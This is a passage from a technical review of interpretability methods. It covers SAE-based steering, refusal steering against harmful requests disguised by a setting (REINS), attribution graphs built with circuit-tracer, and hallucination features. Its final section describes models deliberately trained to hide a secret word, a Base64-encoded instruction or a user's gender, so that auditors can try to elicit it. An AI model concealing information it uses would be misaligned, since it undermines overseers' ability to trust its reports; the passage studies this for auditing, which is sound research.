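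The SAE method adds the decoder direction of the feature with the matching label. An even simpler method replaces d in the same steering rule with a difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. This method needs labelled examples, and Wu and colleagues had another language model write 72 training texts containing each concept. They also compared prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and several kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model's weights. LoReFT trains an edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, reduces this edit to a single trained direction.

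| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

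SAE features ranked last of these seven methods in every setting. Prompting beat them on about 95 per cent of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. Its lead was much larger on the 9B model, presumably because a more capable model follows instructions better.

For every steering method, larger factors made responses follow the instruction less well. The concept score mostly kept rising with the factor at the later layers, but at the earlier ones it rose and then fell.

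The SAE scores depend partly on the accuracy of the feature labels. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature adds something other than the stated concept, and the judge gives it a zero. Prompting avoids this problem because the model receives the label in words. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels explain some of the poor result, since labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. They also tried picking features by how well their activity identified the concept in labelled texts, but these features steered slightly worse on average (0.157 against 0.165).

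### Choosing features by what they do to the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, blames the choice of features for much of this. It separates input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most when projected onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score comes from an experiment:

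1. Run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience,".
2. Run it again with the feature amplified by a factor of 10.
3. Find the token in the feature's list that now ranks highest. Let r be its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary.
4. Calculate (1 − r/|V|) · p, and subtract the same quantity for the unedited run.

The second quantity is close to zero on a neutral opening, so the output score is roughly the probability that the amplified model's next word is one the feature should promote.

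The hair feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary", whereas someone who read only the feature's label would expect the model to write "primary".

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma 2 models, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Features that score high on both can still go wrong in the same way as the "primary" feature. One whose top token is "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

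Selecting features by output score improved steering in two tests. The first counted how many of a feature's 20 promoted tokens appeared in short continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score also measures whether the model produces those tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept. SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.470 at layer 31.

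The paper describes its overall gain as two- to threefold compared with Wu and colleagues' numbers. But its own run without any filter had already scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. Against that run, the filter raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and only 21 per cent at layer 31. Steering came fairly close to LoRA but still scored about half as high as prompting. The comparison slightly favours steering, because the filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods' scores cover all concepts. Someone who wants a particular concept may find that no feature for it passes.

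*Steering LLMs?*, by Jørgensen and Hansen, got a similar result mainly by changing the labels. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, tag posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched features of Gemma 2 9B to these tags by checking which features were active on posts with each tag, then chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites' topics, steering did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench. Prompting also improved, possibly because the tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and it still did better than steering. Dropping the output score from feature selection made only a modest difference, so it's unclear how much of the original failure came from picking input features and how much from bad labels.

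The output score may not be the best filter either. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* ranks features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token, and reports that selecting features this way improved steering by 52.5 per cent over the output score on three models. It also reports a rank correlation of about 0.3 between how interpretable a dictionary is and how well it steers, so the more interpretable of two dictionaries steered better roughly 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The correlation disappeared when features were selected by their effect on confidence.

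Using many features at once may help too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not best. Features whose directions resemble that of a trained probe often steer about as well, perhaps because the dictionary has split one concept among them. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with 100 features and scored higher than prompting in five of seven modes of response. The steering result for each mode is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best over 17 strengths and two budget settings.

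### Side effects on other features

Even a well-chosen feature changes things besides its target. For a small edit, Duan writes the change in another feature j at a later layer as approximately

Δuⱼ ≈ α gⱼ · d,

where gⱼ is the gradient of that feature's strength with respect to the activation. Suppose three later features have values of gⱼ · d equal to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, and we count any change above 0.05 as a side effect. With α = 1 there is one side effect, with α = 2 there are two, and with α = 10 all three features change. Stronger steering therefore affects more features, as well as affecting each one more. A feature whose direction overlaps with many others is also likely to cause more side effects.

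Duan tested whether a feature's properties can predict side effects before steering. The experiment added one unit of a feature's direction to GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for 300 features in each model. It measured how many later features changed, relative to the size of the effect on the output, and whether the effect had a consistent direction across texts. A feature's geometry, its activity alongside other features and its projection onto the vocabulary predicted these results better than the frequency or strength of its activity did.

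When Duan used the predictions to choose new features, the chosen features were better on both measures in GPT-2. In Pythia they were clearly better only on consistency, and in Llama only on side effects. In Gemma the benefit was partial and limited to side effects. The properties that predicted best also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not apply to another. These results cover only a single token and a small edit, so testing how a feature steers whole responses still requires running the steered model on unrelated tasks.

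### Steering towards refusal

These drawbacks are easy to see with refusal, because a model should refuse some requests and answer others. O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal features in 2024, and Duan cites their work as evidence that steering can improve safety while damaging unrelated abilities.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, studied harmful requests disguised by a plausible setting. Their dataset has 900 such requests, each paired with a harmless one about the same setting. The main model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which Qwen-Scope doesn't cover, so they trained their own SAEs. Without steering, the model gave harmful answers to 90 per cent of the requests. The rate is high partly because, when making the dataset, they rewrote requests that this model had answered safely.

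REINS edits two groups of features. The first differs for each request. The method lets the unsteered model begin its answer, uses gradients to find the features that most support that beginning, and sets 12 of them to zero throughout the final response. The second group is fixed and contains two refusal features. To find these, Ding and colleagues calculated

For each feature, Δ is its mean strength on refusals minus its mean strength on neutral answers or on the model's own answers to harmful requests, whichever is larger.

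They then added 5.5 times Δ to each feature's strength for the first eight tokens. For a feature that averages 6 on refusals, 1 on neutral answers and 2 on harmful ones, Δ is 4, so the method adds 22, which raises it far above its usual strength in a refusal.

The table gives the results, in per cent, on 300 held-out requests. One comparison method adapts O'Brien and colleagues' approach. Another, CorrSteer-A, adds features whose activity correlates with the model's refusals.

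| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Safe without refusing | Unusable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Adapted from O'Brien and colleagues | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 |

The last column is important because a method that wrecks the model's writing also stops it from giving harmful answers. On AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, CorrSteer-A reduced harmful answers to zero, but all of its responses were unusable.

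REINS cut harmful answers to below 7 per cent on AdvBench and two other public datasets, with refusals above 70 per cent. It worked less well on smaller models. On Qwen3.5-2B-Base, refusals rose from 2 to 44 per cent and unusable responses from 0 to 13 per cent. On the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, more than half the answers were still harmful.

The same edits have drawbacks on ordinary tasks. Ding and colleagues also tested a gated version, which compares the features active on a prompt with those typical of harmful requests and steers only if they match closely enough.

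| Measure (Qwen3.5-4B-Base) | No steering | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of the paired harmless requests | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GPQA, harder science questions | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 41.7% | 21.4% | 41.4% |
| MT-Bench, open conversation (out of 10) | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

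With steering, the score for following instructions fell by almost half, and the score for conversation fell by more than half. Ding and colleagues call the loss of general ability moderate, which is fair only for the multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice tests require very little writing, so they can miss most of the damage that steering does to a long answer.

The gate removes nearly all of these side effects and hardly changes the results on harmful requests, of which the model refused 62.7 per cent. It opened on 99.3 per cent of the harmful requests and 4.3 per cent of the paired harmless ones. With a gate that accurate, it is unclear why anyone would steer, because a program could print a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens. That would refuse 99.3 per cent of the harmful requests and at most about 8 per cent of the harmless ones, counting those the unsteered model already refuses.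 Ding and colleagues compared REINS only with other SAE methods, not with this option or with a prompt telling the model to refuse. Steering might still give better answers to borderline requests, where a fixed refusal is too blunt, but that would need its own test. If the gate misses a harmful request, both approaches would leave the model's answer unchanged.

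## Tracing one prediction through many features

Steering can show that a feature affects a response, but not how the model reaches its answer without steering. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If features for Dallas, Texas, capital cities and Austin are all active, that list is consistent with two explanations. The model may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it may have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", with the Texas feature active only because Dallas is in Texas.

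An attribution graph adds the connections. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the most likely next tokens. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another, excluding any effect that passes through other nodes. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, the graph should have strong edges from "Dallas" to the Texas feature and from that feature to "Austin".

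Most of the method comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cross-layer transcoders and applied it to closed-weight models. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that makes the same kind of graph for open-weight models.

### Building the graph

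Direct effects between transcoder features are linear once attention is fixed, so the method starts by replacing every MLP with its transcoder. On its own, the resulting replacement model is a poor copy of the original, because each layer's reconstruction error feeds into the next. Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on an 18-layer research model, using prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model matched the original's top token on only half of these prompts.

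A local replacement model, built separately for each prompt, reproduces the original model's outputs exactly. It adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and it freezes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from that prompt. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold.

A feature's score before the threshold is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. With per-layer transcoders, source feature s contributes

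A(s→t) = aₛ (eₜ · J dₛ)

to target feature t. Here aₛ is the source's strength, dₛ is its decoder direction and eₜ is the target's encoder row. The matrix J describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's.

Suppose a Texas feature on the word "Dallas" has strength 4 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and an attention head copies half of that vector to the last token. If a "say Austin" feature there has the encoder row (2, 1), the edge is

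4 × (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4) = 4.

For a cross-layer transcoder, the edge is the sum of such terms over all the layers that the source writes to before the target.

One backward pass from the target gives the vector g = Jᵀeₜ at every earlier layer and position, so there is no need to calculate J for every pair of nodes. Each edge into the target is then aₛ (g · dₛ). In the example, g is (1, 0.5) at "Dallas", which again gives an edge of 4. A single pass gives thousands of edges, and they are exact within the frozen model. Ablating features one by one would take a separate run for each feature, and would measure its total effect on the output without showing the route that effect takes through the model.

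The reconstruction errors contribute to later features too, so the graph has an error node for each layer and position. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder does not show what produced the errors.

### Finding the part that matters

Around a hundred features can be active on each token, so even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the important parts, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. They then add up the strengths of all the paths from each node to the output.

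Here is a made-up graph for the Dallas prompt:

- "Austin" receives 6 from the "say Austin" feature, 2 directly from the word "Dallas" and 2 from error nodes, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
- "Say Austin" receives 4 from the Texas feature and 1 from error nodes, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2.
- The Texas feature receives everything from "Dallas".

The influence of "say Austin" is 0.6, and that of the Texas feature is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. "Dallas" has 0.2 directly and 0.48 through Texas, for a total of 0.68. The error nodes have 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. In a large graph, a single matrix calculation does the same job. If A holds the shares, the sum over paths of every length is

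B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The 0.68 is also this graph's replacement score, the share of the influence that traces back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of direct input to the important nodes that comes from nodes other than error nodes. It counts this input even if it traces back to an error node earlier in the graph.

Because the calculation drops the signs, a feature that pushes against "Austin" can rank as high as one that supports it. Telling them apart requires checking the signed edges.

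Pruning keeps the most influential nodes up to a chosen share of the total. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give the results at four thresholds, with the influence of removed nodes counted as error:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The person reading the graph then groups nodes that play the same role into a "supernode". In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one. This grouping depends on judgement, and a reader who expects a "Texas" step can easily group features to produce one. That is a good reason to treat the finished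 diagram as a hypothesis and test it by editing the features.

### The Dallas prompt in circuit-tracer

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, work through the Dallas prompt with Gemma 2 2B and a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features.

1. Load the model and its transcoders. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library leaves their decoders on disk and moves them to the GPU only when it needs them. Memory use is then close to that of the model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB for this model and up to 40 GB for larger ones.
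2. Choose the outputs to explain. By default, the library takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95 per cent of the probability.
3. Run the backward passes, which give a table of the direct effects between all the nodes.
4. Prune the graph. The published example code keeps 80 per cent of the node influence and 95 per cent of the edge influence.
5. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature, label the features and group them. In the annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues put on Neuronpedia, the "Texas" group has six features at the word "Dallas", from layer 4 to layer 20.
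6. Edit the groups and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The second step affects what the graph explains. "Austin" had a probability of 0.441, and the five most likely tokens had a combined probability of 0.648. The next five can't have added more than 0.18, so the library would have used all ten tokens. It weights them by probability, which gives "Austin" between 53 and 68 per cent of the weight and the rest to continuations such as "not" and "the". A user who only wants to explain why "Austin" scores higher than "Texas" can trace the difference between those two scores instead.

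Finally, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength (presumably their strength on the Oakland prompt). They made these changes only in layers 16 to 21. The prompt is worded slightly differently in the chart of results. The probabilities changed as follows.

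| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | under 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | under 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

These edits are very large, far outside the features' natural range. But "not" and "the" hardly changed, and a model broken by the edit would be unlikely to name the right capital. The rise of "San" fits this less well, because several Californian cities begin with it but the capital doesn't. Part of the effect may be to favour words related to California in general, without the step of finding the capital.

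*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a test that separates the two steps better. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", while suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Each edit removed one part of the answer and left the other in place. Lin calls this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof. It is also unclear how often the model takes this route, because the graph for a similar prompt also has shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

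### Limits on model size and prompt length

When Hanna and colleagues published the library, it could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open-source tools had stopped at 2 billion. Newer versions go further. Version 0.5.0, which PyPI's *circuit-tracer* describes, lists transcoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 up to 27B and a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b. The Gemma 3 models need a backend that uses nnsight instead of TransformerLens. It supports most models on Hugging Face, but it is still experimental, slower and less economical with memory. The default edge threshold on the command line is now 0.98, so graphs made with different versions may differ for that reason alone. (The package comes from an account called Caerii, while the citation on its page points to Decode Research's repository, so it is worth checking which copy one is installing.)

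Prompt length limits tracing more than model size does. The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the table of effects between them grows with the square of prompt length. The library therefore traces at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, which still produces a table of more than 56 million entries. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same cap, on the grounds that the remaining nodes are unlikely to matter and large graphs are hard to fit in memory. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B to its graph tool in August 2025, it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens, which is too short for many of the conversations in which people see odd behaviour.

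### Which findings survived intervention

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review on Neuronpedia. Several groups had by then rebuilt the method independently. The review concludes that the graphs are generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces, and that the behaviours found in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence behind the main examples varies a lot:

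| Claim from the graph | Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer "Austin" goes through Texas | Gemma 2 2B | Swap Texas for California; suppress each step | "Sacramento"; "Albany" or "Texas" |
| The output language is separate from the sport | Gemma 2 2B | Suppress the Spanish features | English continuation |
| Clause features affect how the model reads an ambiguous sentence | Llama 3.2 1B | Change the clause features | Different continuation |
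| Plural-subject features feed into the choice of verb | Gemma 2 2B | None reported | – |

The language example uses the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph has one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish. Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish group to −2 times its normal strength at every token except the start marker. The model then wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead of "baloncesto en la NBA".

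The sport stayed the same and the language changed, as expected from the graph. But this is only one sampled continuation, and Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the edit may have changed more than the language. In the shared graph, the group contains 13 features at layers 17 to 25 and has a broader label, "Spanish / non-English text". The experiment doesn't show whether the same features would be active on a French prompt.

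The example sentence comes from work by Hanna and Mueller. In "Because the suspect changed the file", the file may be what the suspect changed, or it may be the subject of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". Changing the features that track the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence changed which reading the model continued with.

For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues show a graph of how Gemma 2 2B continues "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. One feature in the graph appears to respond to the ends of plural subjects, which the model would need to choose the right verb form. Without an intervention, though, this is only a plausible reading of one graph.

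A successful intervention supports only the link it tests, because every edge in the graph describes the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict the original model's behaviour across many pairs of features. They compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same edits in the local replacement model and in the original model. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over later layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

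### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The choice of transcoder affects how long those chains are. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next, when they used per-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1, because one feature can write to all later layers. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

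Shorter paths lose less to error nodes. On a different prompt, the completeness scores of the two kinds were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The difference in path length roughly explains this gap. A path of 2.3 steps that keeps 80 per cent of the influence at each step keeps about 60 per cent overall (0.8^2.3), while a path of 3.7 steps that keeps 78 per cent at each step keeps about 40 per cent.

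The Gemma Scope 2 comparison mentioned earlier also supports this, since cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features for the same share of influence. McDougall and colleagues plotted cumulative influence against the number of nodes for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", and the cross-layer curve was above the per-layer curve throughout. Skip connections raised both curves.

That result comes from a single prompt, and the joint review found less benefit from skip connections. On 260 prompts in GPT-2, per-layer transcoders with skip connections had lower reconstruction error than those without, but their replacement scores were generally no better. The reviewers suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections gave a net advantage. Also, the curves show how concentrated the influence is, while the replacement score shows how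 much of it traces back to the input.

Cross-layer transcoders did better in GPT-2 even with the number of parameters held equal, though the reviewers say per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. But the shorter cross-layer graphs can leave out steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph does not. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

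### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph treats attention patterns as fixed. It shows what an attention head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. Suppose a feature on the last token raises a head's attention weight on "Dallas" from 0.1 to 0.5. The graph includes the information copied at the full weight of 0.5, but it has no edge for the feature's role in raising that weight.

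This may explain an oddity in one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suggest that the word mainly affects where the model attends. Their interventions couldn't have revealed this effect, because the interventions also held the attention patterns fixed.

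Researchers have since added attention to the graphs. The joint review mentions one such method, which nobody had yet reproduced on open models. By April 2026, according to Lin and colleagues, Neuronpedia could make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using work by a group called OpenMOSS. These graphs have a second type of feature, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), for the attention layers. For each Lorsa node, the site lists the features that contributed most to the attention score, including pairs with one feature at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. In the example above, the missing feature could appear in such a pair. But Lorsa, like a transcoder, is a trained approximation, so it probably adds its own reconstruction errors.

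### When error nodes dominate

Researchers cannot trace a prediction back past an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. According to the joint review, error nodes are often so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits. In a graph with a replacement score of 0.37, most of the influence on the output comes from parts of the computation that no feature describes. Even if the labelled path through that graph is real, it may be only a minor part of the explanation.

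Larger dictionaries help, with diminishing returns. In the one test that the review describes, extra training of the transcoders directly on the model's predictions brought a GPT-2 replacement model's predictions closer to the original's (the divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20) but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705. The reviewers say a different balance in the training objective might do better.

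The review recommends training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to the desired size, because very sparse transcoders lose information that pruning can't restore.

### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Each graph explains one next-token prediction on one prompt. The joint review compares it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds two numbers in general. Earlier research found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. The reviewers think transcoders can break up such a geometric structure, because their training rewards preserving the information but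 not the geometry.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found the same problem with GPT-2. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others did so whatever the year. One feature promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with this task. According to the joint review, this picture differs somewhat from the circuit that earlier research found, probably because sparse transcoders favour narrow features. Comparing graphs for many different years might give a more general account.

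Another option is to look at the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Multiplying one feature's decoder direction by a later feature's encoder row gives a fixed connection V between them. Many of these connections are meaningless, because two features that are never active together can still have a large V. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how the features behave on real text:

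V′ = V · mean(aᵢ aⱼ) / mean(aⱼ),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the strengths of the earlier and the later feature. If V is 5 but the two are never active together, V′ is 0. If V is 1 and the earlier feature has a strength of 2 whenever the later one is active, V′ is 2. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this filtered out many unrelated connections. It handles inhibition badly, though. A feature that reliably switches another off is never active with it, so V′ is 0 for a connection that matters a great deal.

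Tracing a single token does not explain a whole response, such as a refusal. Version 0.5.0 of the library accepts any direction as the target, so a researcher could get closer to explaining one by tracing what feeds into a direction associated with refusal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly uses circuit-tracer to trace what leads to the concept that a linear probe detects.

### Labelling graphs automatically

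Comparing many graphs is slow because people have to read each one. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic feature labels but found human labels more reliable. They also tried clustering the features by decoder direction or by edges, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to models that also take images as input, still relies on human experts to get from the graph to the final circuit.

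*ADAG* (2026) tries to automate this part. It builds its graphs from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, groups the neurons into clusters and generates a description of each cluster. The experiments cover questions about capitals and arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. They include steering with multipliers of 0 and 2, which tests more than whether the descriptions sound plausible. Such a test is important because a language model given features for Dallas, Texas and Austin will probably propose a route through Texas, whatever the edges are. It would also be useful to give any automatic reader a graph with shuffled edges and check whether its explanation changes.

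## What studies have found about hallucination, hidden knowledge and reasoning

Gemma 2 2B can recall the capital it needs for the Dallas prompt, but it has nothing to recall when a question names a basketball player who doesn't exist. It may reply that it has no information, or it may invent a birthplace. The invented birthplace is a hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported.

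### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about each one. They counted entities as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

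They then recorded the Gemma Scope residual-stream features at the last token of each name. A candidate "unknown" feature gets the score

s = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active,

and a "known" feature gets the reverse. They calculated s separately for the four types of entity and ranked features by their lowest score. Suppose feature A scores 0.9 on films, songs and cities but 0.1 on players, while feature B scores 0.6 on everything. A has the higher average, 0.7, but B ranks first because its lowest score is 0.6. This favours features that work for any type of entity. They also dropped features that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

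The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often, as expected.

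### Steering between declining and inventing

The chat versions of Gemma 2 sometimes decline to answer a question because they lack the information. To test whether the features affect this, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model on 100 questions about unknown entities, using SAEs trained on the base model. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message, then counted responses containing stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

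In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100 per cent for all four types of entity, and steering with the "known" feature lowered them slightly. In single examples, steering made the model decline a question about a famous player and invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (with the Llama Scope SAEs) showed similar but weaker effects.

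These edits are very large, with a strength α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation itself. If the edit is at right angles to the activation, the rescaling described earlier shrinks the original content to 45 per cent of its former size. The size of the edits alone can't explain the refusals, since the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals at a similar strength. But the experiment doesn't show that the "unknown" feature has this effect at the strengths it normally reaches.

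In a different edit, Ferrando and colleagues applied directional ablation, described earlier, to the model's weights instead of its activations, so that no component could write anything along the "unknown" feature's direction. Refusals fell considerably. This edit adds nothing artificial, so it is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction. However, it removes more than deleting one feature would, because it affects every layer and token.

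### A possible mechanism

When the model recalls a fact, attention heads in the later layers copy information from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name, even for known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. Ferrando and colleagues ran the same test with a random vector of equal length for comparison. In the 9B model, the "unknown" features had subtler effects.

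This suggests that the feature stops the heads from retrieving facts about an unfamiliar name. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would not show this causal path.

Steering with these features also affected the model's answer when it was asked whether it was sure it knew an entity. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B was biased towards "yes", even for unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature on known names reduced this bias, and adding the "known" feature on unknown names increased it slightly.

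Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong answer when the model answers. They used the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, with a public SAE that isn't part of Gemma Scope, and read the features at the last token before the answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 73.2 per cent. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, comparing the feature's strength would identify the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On web text, the feature is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general.

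### Recallable or merely familiar?

The main weakness of the entity experiments is that names the model can recall facts about are nearly always familiar names too. The model has no facts about the song "Turquoise Submarine", but the title is also an odd phrase. A feature that only detects unusual names would do well on every comparison above. Discarding the entities between known and unknown makes it even harder to tell whether a feature tracks recallable facts or familiar names. One could test this on famous names whose facts the model gets wrong and obscure names whose facts it gets right.

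The difference matters for preventing hallucinations. If the features track familiarity, a model may be most likely to invent facts about a famous person whose details it can't recall, because the "known" feature would be active and the "unknown" one wouldn't. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, mostly concerns reasoning but similarly warns that hallucination features can be useful for controlling a model and still represent something simpler than their label suggests.

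### Models trained to keep a secret

A model can also deny having information that it uses, which is the reverse of hallucinating. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this so they could check an auditor's guesses against a known answer.

| Model | Secret | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo (Gemma 2 9B) | A word, such as "gold", which the model gives hints about | The word, in one guess |
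| Side constraint (Llama 3.3 70B) | An instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, written in the Base64 code | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User gender (Gemma 2 9B) | That the user is female (or male, in a second version) | Male or female, in one guess |

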